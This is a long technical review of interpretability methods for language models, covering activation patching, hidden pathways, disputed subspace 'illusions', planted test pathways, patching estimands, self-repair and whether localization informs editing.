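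The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The loss also needs natural examples of the combination the edit should produce. The existing dataset for the Llama experiment contained few, so the researchers generated a suitable text for each swap. In the two-input network with equal inputs, no such example exists, because no permitted input gives a = 1 and b = 0.

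## Right output through the wrong pathway

Even an edit that stays close to natural activations may switch on part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues define a *hidden pathway* as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on the natural activations for a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour under an edit. The second unit of the two-input network is a hidden pathway. Setting a to 2 switches it on, but a careful researcher would notice because the output is one that no natural run produces. A hidden pathway is harder to notice when it produces exactly the output the researcher predicted.

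Grant and colleagues show this with a small circuit that sorts inputs into class A and class B. It takes four activations, h, and adds up three units, ReLU(Wh + b), where the rows of W are

(0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and b = (−0.5, −0.5, 0).

A sum s above 0 means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. To turn B into A, a researcher might use mean-difference patching, which here adds the difference between the class averages:

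(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Run | Activations h | Three units | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
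| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

Both edits succeed, so the success rate is 100%. But case 1 switches to A only because of the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. In case 2, the three units end up at (0.25, 0, 0), the same values a natural class-A input produces, so nothing later in the network could distinguish the edited state from the natural one.

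Grant and colleagues point out that projecting the edited activation back onto the class-A activations silences the third unit and undoes the switch to A. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. But the projection also undoes the switch in case 2, so it does not distinguish the two cases. In both, the nearest point on the line between the two class-A activations is their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0 and the circuit would classify the input as B. Comparing which units are active, which Grant and colleagues also recommend, does distinguish the cases.

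### Side effects that wait for a context

An edit can also do what the researcher wants in every context tested and something else elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. To illustrate it, they extend the circuit so that it chooses the highest of three scores, with ties going to the earlier letter:

- A = first unit + second unit + 0.5 × third unit
- B = 0.25
- C = third unit + v − 1, where v is a number that the context supplies

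In the edited case 1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. When v is 0, the circuit answers A, as intended, but once v exceeds 0.75, it answers C. Without the edit, this input gives C only when v exceeds 1.25. For v between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit therefore produces C, which is neither the original class nor the intended one, because the third unit has reduced the margin that normally keeps C from winning. Grant and colleagues advise testing edits in varied contexts, but concede that nobody can test every context.

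### Patching a direction that does nothing by itself

Mean-difference patching can add a vector that no pair of runs would supply. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that even swapping a subspace between two natural runs can activate a hidden pathway, if the subspace combines two kinds of direction. A *disconnected* direction differs between the two runs but doesn't affect later layers. A *dormant* direction can change the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching either one alone has no effect.

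Let c be a disconnected direction and d a dormant one, perpendicular and each of length 1, and patch along v = (c + d)/√2. The patched activation is

h_new = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v.

The two runs don't differ along d. If they differ by Δ along c, the bracket equals Δ/√2, so

h_new = h_base + (Δ/2)c + (Δ/2)d.

Later layers ignore the change along c but respond to the change along d, so the patch makes a previously irrelevant difference affect them. When c and d are mixed at an angle α, the patch changes the activation along d by Δ cos α sin α, which is largest when they are mixed equally, at 45 degrees.

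Makelov and his coauthors give an example with three hidden activations, h = (x, 0, x), and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals the input x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. With x = 1 in the base run and x = 5 in the source run, patching h₃ gives the activations (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃, gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

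Transformers have many ignored directions. Each feedforward network in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations and multiplies them by a matrix that outputs 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. The researchers used DAS to find a single direction for the position of the repeated name in the earlier task about Mary and John. They searched in layer 8, whose feedforward network had played no significant part in the known circuit. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100% removes the preference for the right name, and a larger reduction reverses it.

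| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 feedforward activations | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 14% | 128% |
| The ignored part alone | 0% | 14% |

(No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so in the last column "ignored" means ignored by the three Name Mover heads when they choose where to attend.)

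In the feedforward layer, the learned direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, and replacing the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Only the heads known to supply the position signal write to it, which is further evidence that the model uses it. In another test, the researchers trained DAS on a feedforward network with random weights and added the change from each patch to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more. The result therefore required only the layer's place between the heads that send the signal and the heads that read it, not anything the layer had learned.

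The same algebra also applies to methods that edit a model's facts by changing its weights. For any patch along one direction of the hidden activations, there is a rank-one matrix that can be added to the layer's output weights to change the layer's output at that token by the same amount. A researcher can therefore make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing a layer that never stored its location. This would explain why such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found.

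### Is it an illusion?

The paper calls these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is faulty and that the experiments don't support the claim.

Their case against the definition uses the same three-activation network. The direction (0, 0, 1), which reads only h₃, is supposed to be the genuine one. It also has an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the genuine direction would count as an illusion under the test.

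The 20% comes from using the remainder at its shortened length. The original test patches the subspace that the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1, and this returns the output to 5. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion, although Wu and colleagues say it would make it worse. The same happens for the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and removing the part of any other direction that doesn't affect the output leaves that one. The test therefore gives the same result for both directions here, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion but not their calculation. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the feedforward output depends on 768 directions.

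Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary along ignored directions, so a feature the network uses will often have a component along them. They are right, which means that component is suspicious only if the effect depends on it. They also say that interchange interventions stay among the states that inputs can produce. This is true of patching the whole activation, but the disputed patch produces the state (3, 2, 1), where h₂ = 2, and every input gives h₂ = 0.

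Their objections to the experiments are mixed. They read the results as a failure to find anything, because the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the unedited sentences right. They add that the logit measure exaggerates small effects, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. The original paper had anticipated this objection. It argued that circuits spread a signal over several components, so one component that consistently removes half of the preference matters, and three such components would reverse it.

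The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and his coauthors trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction matches a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and that nobody should expect it to work on other facts. The experiment on names avoids this problem because it used new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing.

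When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, DAS reached an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feedforward activations, much as before. Both groups therefore agree on where the position signal is, and both expect directions like the disputed one to be common. They disagree about how to interpret such a direction. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that the layer might contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel until the patch separates them. They find this less likely, partly because the random layer gave the same result. The choice matters little for a claim about how GPT-2 normally picks the name, because the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing whether the effects cancel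 or one direction is dormant.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a reason to distrust learned directions that have a larger effect than the whole activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, they prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In layer 8, the direction scored 47% and the whole −8%, so the rest should contribute about −55%. They also found that DAS tends to select such parts because its usual loss rewards larger effects. When they changed only the loss, to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. An excess therefore doesn't prove that a pathway is hidden. The residual-stream direction also exceeded the whole activation, by 141% to 124%, and it passed the other checks.

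*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that carry little information about one another, without rewarding the effect of patching them. The reasoning is that values from different runs can then combine more freely without creating unnatural states. The paper patches these subspaces in the residual stream, as Makelov and his coauthors advise.

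### Pathways planted on purpose

This dispute is hard to resolve partly because nobody knows for certain which pathways GPT-2 uses. Liu and Chen avoid this problem by adding hidden pathways of their own to four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). Their two tasks are subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and a gender task, where it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

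Each planted unit reads the input to a later feedforward layer, x, along a direction u:

unit = ReLU(u · x − t), where t is the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, plus a small margin.

The unit is therefore 0 on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers don't change. It switches on only when an edit pushes u · x past anything those prompts produce. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can reach them by overshooting. The rest read directions along which natural activations hardly vary. The four families of pathway differ in where the units send their output:

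- *Silent* pathways write straight to the scores of the answers or of random tokens.
- *Hijacking* pathways drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- *Distributed* pathways drive 64 such neurons.
- *In-range* pathways drive 128 neurons but never push any of them outside its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

To find out whether an edit relied on the pathways, Liu and Chen repeated it with the pathways switched off. They counted the edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it had produced the intended answer with the pathways on but failed to with them off. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, pathway and location of the edit. The interventions included ordinary patches, mean-difference patches at up to five times the normal strength, and several versions of DAS.

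They then asked which measurements could distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones without access to the switch. They scored each measurement by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the measurement is higher for a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than for a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measurement gives 1. A score below 0.5 means the measurement tends to be higher for genuine successes.

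| Measurement | Silent, hijacking and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance to a flat surface through the neighbours (local PCA) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' check on other natural runs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
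| Hidden-Pathway Contribution, clamping every neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution, with local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The ranges cover the four models and both tasks. The first two distances never exceed 0.62, and on the gender task they are below 0.5 for every model and family. So the edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can trigger a pathway that favours the intended answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger edit.

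The same two distances appear to do reasonably well on an easier task. Among all interventions, including failures, they scored 0.53 to 0.84 at detecting edits for which the pathways supplied over half of the margin. Validating them this way would mislead a researcher about how useful they are for checking successful edits.

### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

The last two rows of the table are versions of Liu and Chen's own test, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC). It removes unnatural activity after the edit and measures how much of the decision goes with it:

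1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer and each feedforward neuron after the place of the edit, record the range that covers all but the most extreme 0.2% of the neuron's values at the final token.
2. Make the edit and note the answer and the logit difference, LD.
3. Make the same edit again, but force every later neuron into the range recorded for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped output of the previous ones. Call the new logit difference LD_clamped.
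4. Divide the lost margin by a typical natural one:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median natural |LD|.

Suppose the median natural margin is 4, the edit gives a logit difference of 3, and clamping lowers it to −1. The drop is 4, so HPC is 4/4 = 1, which means unnatural activity contributed as much to the logit difference as the median natural margin. In Grant and colleagues' circuit, the third unit is 0 for both natural class-A inputs. Clamping it to 0 removes the whole score of 0.5 in the edited case 1 and changes nothing in case 2, so the test correctly distinguishes the two cases here.

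When individual neurons leave their natural range, HPC scores 0.82 or higher on every model. Clamping is important because unusual activity may not affect the answer, and measuring only how unusual the later activity looks gives scores as low as 0.57. A stricter version of HPC, which clamps only neurons that are almost never active in natural runs, catches silent pathways but scores 0.51 to 0.77 on hijacking and distributed pathways, because those use neurons that are often active in natural runs.

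These high scores are less impressive than they look, because clamping a silent unit to its natural range sets it to 0, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They describe the silent, hijacking and distributed pathways as a sanity check and treat the in-range pathways as the real test.

On in-range pathways, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, because values can each be in range yet never occur together in natural runs. For example, two neurons might each range from 0 to 1 but always add up to 1. An edit that sets both to 1 would pass the range check, but projecting the pair onto the line where they add up to 1 would move it to (0.5, 0.5) and expose the edit. Liu and Chen's local version does something similar in many dimensions, using the 30 nearest natural activations that go with the same answer. It raised the scores to between 0.73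 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but scored 0.57 on gender in GPT-2 and 0.48 on gender in Qwen. None of the measurements worked reliably on gender in Qwen.

### When the search itself finds the pathway

DAS can find edits that work through a hidden pathway, because it searches for whatever direction produces the desired answer, and a planted pathway can be easier to use than the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijacking or distributed pathways, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of its successful edits on the gender task. A researcher who saw only the success rate, which reached 91% in GPT-2, would have had no reason to suspect this.

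DAS used the pathways less for agreement, probably because the natural signal is strong. The share of successes that depended on them was at most 7% in GPT-2, but 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. Even directions trained on the original models, which had no planted pathways, later activated them. When Liu and Chen applied these directions at up to four times the normal strength, the pathways dominated 31–63% of the gender successes in the three larger models.

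They also tried a restricted DAS, which could use neither the 32 directions of greatest natural variation nor the direction DAS had found in the original model. If the genuine signal lies in those excluded directions, any success must come from somewhere else. On gender, restricted DAS still succeeded in 8–26% of cases, depending on the model and the pathway, and the planted pathways dominated 76–100% of those successes. This reproduces the effect Makelov and his coauthors described, with the pathway known in advance. But on agreement in the Pythia models, the pathways dominated only about 20–51% of the successes, so some of the genuine signal probably lay outside the excluded directions.

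In GPT-2, Liu and Chen partly fixed this by adding a penalty to the DAS loss for moving later feedforward activations away from those that natural runs with the intended answer produce. On gender, the share of successes that the pathways dominated fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. So DAS could find the model's own mechanism when the loss penalized the shortcut. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, which succeeded less often, and the pathways still dominated 92–100% of its remaining gender successes. Nobody has yet reported the penalty's effect in the larger models.

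### Do ordinary models have hidden pathways?

Planted pathways can show whether a detector works and whether DAS will exploit a shortcut that exists, but not how often training creates such shortcuts. Liu and Chen made theirs strong enough that passing the threshold by one natural standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3, and a trained model may not contain anything comparable.

They therefore also ran HPC on the unmodified models and counted the successful edits that scored above 1. For ordinary patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen. Restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B, with only one component of natural variation excluded, produced 2,232 successful edits, and none scored above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a direction outside the obvious subspace can still carry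 the genuine signal.

Qwen was the exception. With one or four components excluded, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12–14% of its successes on gender. All of these high-scoring successes came from edits at the final token. The strict version of HPC flagged none of them, so the edits seem to push ordinary neurons beyond their usual range instead of activating normally silent ones. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong. Clamping can also trigger compensation in later layers, so the lost margin is an imperfect estimate.

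The low figures elsewhere help rule out only pathways that push individual neurons out of their range. In the models with planted pathways, a threshold of 1 caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. HPC also clamps only feedforward neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second layer.

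A pathway is "hidden" only relative to a particular set of inputs. Liu and Chen's units are inactive on the benchmark prompts, but other text might activate them. Similarly, a neuron that never responds to sentences about keys and cabinets may contribute to the network's normal processing of a recipe or a computer program.

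## What effect the intervention measures

Even an edit with none of the faults described so far measures only one quantity, which is easy to mistake for another. An experiment's *estimand* is the exact quantity it is meant to measure. Activation patching has several possible estimands, and one can be 0 while another is 1.

Here, p is the prompt whose output a researcher wants to explain, q is a contrasting prompt, and M is a component, such as an attention head. Y(p) is the output on p, and Y(p, M_q) is the output on p when M has the value it takes on q. Two prompts and two values of M make four runs, and each effect below combines their outputs. The last column is for the two-input network, with M = a, p = (1,1) and q = (0,0).

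| Effect | Formula | Runs needed | Value for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the prompt | Y(p) − Y(q) | p and q | 1 |
| Indirect effect through M, by denoising | Y(q, M_p) − Y(q) | p (to store M), q, patched q | 0 |
| Indirect effect through M, by noising | Y(p) − Y(p, M_q) | p, q (to store M), patched p | 1 |
| Direct effect, bypassing M | Y(p, M_q) − Y(q) | q (also to store M), patched p | 0 |
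| Interaction | Y(p) − Y(q, M_p) − Y(p, M_q) + Y(q) | All four | 1 |

The values for b are the same, since the output needs both variables. The two denoising effects therefore add up to 0, and the two noising effects add up to 2. The output changes by 1, so neither pair of scores can be read as shares of that change.

The interaction is how much the effect of one variable changes when the others change. Here a has no effect when b is 0 and the full effect when b is 1, so the total effect is entirely interaction. In a network that computes OR, such as y = min(1, a + b), the effect of a is 1 when measured by denoising and 0 when measured by noising, and the interaction is −1.

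Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient and noising tests whether it is necessary, in both cases with everything else as it was in the base run. A component can be sufficient merely because it comes late in the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its stored value already reflects the head's output, even though the head is still necessary.

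The names of these effects can mislead because authors use them differently. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the denoising version, but other authors use the same name for the noising version and call Pearl's quantity the "pure indirect effect". Researchers who report a natural indirect effect should therefore state which run they edited.

### Interaction inside the patching score

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction, as the formulas in the table show. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that researchers have read noising scores as a component's own contribution and overlooked the interaction in them. The interaction has many opportunities to arise in transformers because the residual stream carries information around every component. After a patch, the later layers combine M's new value with information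 from the original prompt that bypassed M.

To see how large the interaction can be, let δM and δB be the changes in M and in its bypass between the two prompts, and let Ψ be the map from the residual stream z to the output. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram, so

interaction = Ψ(z + δM + δB) − Ψ(z + δM) − Ψ(z + δB) + Ψ(z) = δMᵀ H δB,

where z is the residual stream on q and H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore at most the length of δM times the length of δB times the greatest curvature of Ψ in that region. If Ψ is affine there, the interaction is zero however far apart the prompts are.

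The two-input network shows both cases, although its ReLU has a kink instead of smooth curvature. Starting from (1,1), we can lower a and b by ε each instead of all the way to 0. While ε is at most ½, the first unit stays on. Lowering one variable reduces the output by ε, lowering both reduces it by 2ε, and the interaction is zero. Beyond ½, lowering both turns the unit off, and the interaction becomes 2ε − 1, which is 1 for the full change. A researcher who tried only small changes would conclude that a and b contribute independently.

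Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by both effects. For GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On the task of supplying the right name, it was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt merely swapped the names. When that prompt used three different names, so that none was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. These are some of the individual heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of the last kind:

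| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repetition | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |

Noising alone would suggest that the main Name Mover barely matters and that the second one does harm. If we used only denoising, we would miss the heads that detect the repetition and pass that information on, because their signal has little effect unless other heads can use it.

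The obvious remedies each fail in a predictable way:

- *Rank by denoising instead.* The published circuit has 26 heads, nine of which detect or pass on the repetition early in the network. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26. Denoising keeps only one of them.
- *Use more similar prompts.* Swapping the names removes most of the interaction, but noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including the one in layer 5 that came second before.
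- *Patch whole groups.* This adds interactions within the group. A group of 26 heads contains about 67 million subsets of two or more, each with its own interaction term.

Ablation results illustrate the last problem. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating just the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, because those heads then pushed the output towards the wrong name.

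Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the interaction and report it. That seems right, because the interaction belongs in the noising score when the question is how much disabling a head would reduce performance on a given prompt, with a given replacement value. Including it misleads only if readers take the score as a contribution the head would make in any context.

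You also can't tell from a head's interaction score which other heads it interacts with. Of four backup heads that behave like Name Movers, three have almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are ablated, even though all four have negative interactions, which suggest redundancy with the Name Movers.

### Does a head's effect carry over?

Circuit explanations reuse scores from single patches to predict what happens when several components change at once. Kadu and colleagues calculated how much those scores leave undetermined. If the logit difference is a cubic polynomial in the outputs of two heads, each summarised by one number, the polynomial has ten coefficients. When the connection between the heads is affine, patching one head at a time determines only seven combinations of those coefficients, leaving three of the ten dimensions (30%) undetermined. With five heads, 40 of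 56 dimensions (71.4%) are undetermined.

Which terms can be hidden depends on the connection. In the idealised cases, a normalisation step hides only polynomials of degree five or more, and a softmax hides no polynomials. In the trained models, such terms were faint but still visible.

Two extra runs test the matter directly. Let A be the upstream head and B the downstream one, with base values A₀ and B₀ and replacement values u and v. The *transport contrast* is

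T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, B₀)] − [Y(A₀, v) − Y(A₀, B₀)].

The second bracket is B's ordinary patching effect. The first is B's effect after A has changed, and measuring it requires the two extra runs because B recomputes when only A is patched. If T is zero, B's effect is the same after A changes. In the two-input network, where a is A, b is B and the base run is (0,0), raising b adds 1 to the output when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0, so T = 1.

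For the Name Movers and the heads that steer them, the typical discrepancy was the 2.62% reported earlier. That figure is an average over 256 combinations of u and v in each run, and in the median run the worst combination was off by 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both size limits in all eight sentence templates. A comparison with heads outside the circuit failed because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

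This small interaction is compatible with the large ones in the table. The test holds the Name Mover's output fixed, so it measures only how the rest of the model combines the two heads' outputs. The upstream heads are known to work by changing the Name Mover's output, which the test prevents.

### When later components compensate

In the work on compensation, "total" and "direct" have new meanings because the component itself is the cause. A component's *total effect* is the change in the output when everything after it recomputes. Its *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logits, with no later component responding. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing a component often does less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would, although one would expect it to do at least as much.

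"The Hydra Effect" studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. The study replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs on 15 other prompts and recorded the direct effect of every layer before and after. When layer 18 was ablated this way, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Some late feedforward layers normally lower the score of the leading token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of what the ablation removed.

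Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Experiments on ordinary text found self-repair for single heads in several model families. It was incomplete on average and very uneven. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

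Possibly 30% of it comes from the final normalisation, without any later component responding. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges whatever remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after. With a logit of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of only 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

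Self-repair doesn't make an edit unclean. Later components compensate only because the edited component has changed, so their compensation is part of the total effect. A small total effect therefore doesn't prove that the edited component does little.

The word "repair" suggests a mechanism that waits for damage, which may be wrong. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four instruction-tuned models judge statements true or false. They found one or two neurons in each model that carry much of the verdict, and scaled that signal by a factor λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). Within this range, the contribution of a later unit was close to a straight line:

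contribution = own + γλ.

Suppose own is 0 and γ is −1. The unit then lowers the score by 1 in every normal run and by 0 when the signal is removed. In an ablation, this change would look like a repair of 1, although the unit has only stopped opposing the missing signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at the values in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

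Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think they have found one, but their evidence covers only one task and units they chose for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law.

This kind of opposition is common in unedited runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with typical cosine similarities of −0.15 to −0.3. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this tendency can't fully explain its backup heads.

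### Following a single path

A researcher who wants a component's effect without the compensation can use path patching, which lets an edit reach only one chosen receiver:

1. Store the activations of the base run and the source run.
2. Run the base prompt with the sender's value from the source run, hold every component between sender and receiver at its base value, and record the input that reaches the receiver.
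3. Run the base prompt again, give the receiver that input, and let everything after it recompute.

If the receiver is the final logits, the second step already gives the direct effect, and no later component can compensate. In the two-input network, setting a to 2 in the run (1,0) raises y from 0 to 2. Sending the new value only to the first unit, or only to the second, raises y to 1.

Path patching is an intervention on the receiver's input, and researchers should describe it that way. It isn't an atomic intervention on the sender, because it replaces the sender's value for one receiver and leaves the old value in place for the others.

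Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two arrangements that ordinary patching can't tell apart. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and amplifies or cancels A's effect, as when a head has a compensating backup.

Backup heads may compensate for an ablation through an indirect path. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared ablating a group of retrieval heads with deleting their contribution only from the inputs of selected backup heads. The full ablation raised the backups' direct contribution on average, while the deletion left it nearly unchanged or slightly lower. So the backups were not simply responding to the loss of direct input from the retrieval heads, and a researcher who tested only that direct path would have concluded that they don't compensate.

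### Causes that hide one another

If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, the bottle might still have broken if only one of them had thrown. This example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, is a standard problem for theories that define a cause as something the effect depends on. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies it to neural networks. If two neurons can each raise a third almost to its maximum alone, ablating either one changes little, so a search that ablates one component at a time would discard both.

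He distinguishes this *overdetermination* from *preemption*, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have had the same effect otherwise. His example of preemption is backup heads. Preemption is easier to handle because a researcher who has found the first cause can ablate it and look for whatever takes over. With overdetermination, the researcher has no indication of where to start. Mueller advises ablating active components and also injecting high values into inactive ones, which would reveal either neuron.

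He also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of redundant components usually add together, so ablating one alone still has a measurable effect.

Dependence is also not always transitive: B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Patching results that show A affecting B and B affecting the output therefore don't establish that A affects the output. Mueller expects such failures to be common in networks, where B is seldom the only path from A to the output.

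### An edit can work where the mechanism isn't

To confirm that they have located a mechanism, researchers often edit the model there and check for the behaviour they predicted. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the encoding of its subject, restored the feedforward outputs of five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. Then they used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one feedforward layer, to replace the fact with a false one.

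If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, tracing results should correlate positively with editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer but the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. It added only about 3 points even for the goal they designed to resemble tracing, which used the same noisy input.

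The results suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing measures which activations carry the fact during a normal run, while editing measures where changing the weights can change the answer. The two results are compatible, but a successful edit is not evidence about which activations normally carry the fact.

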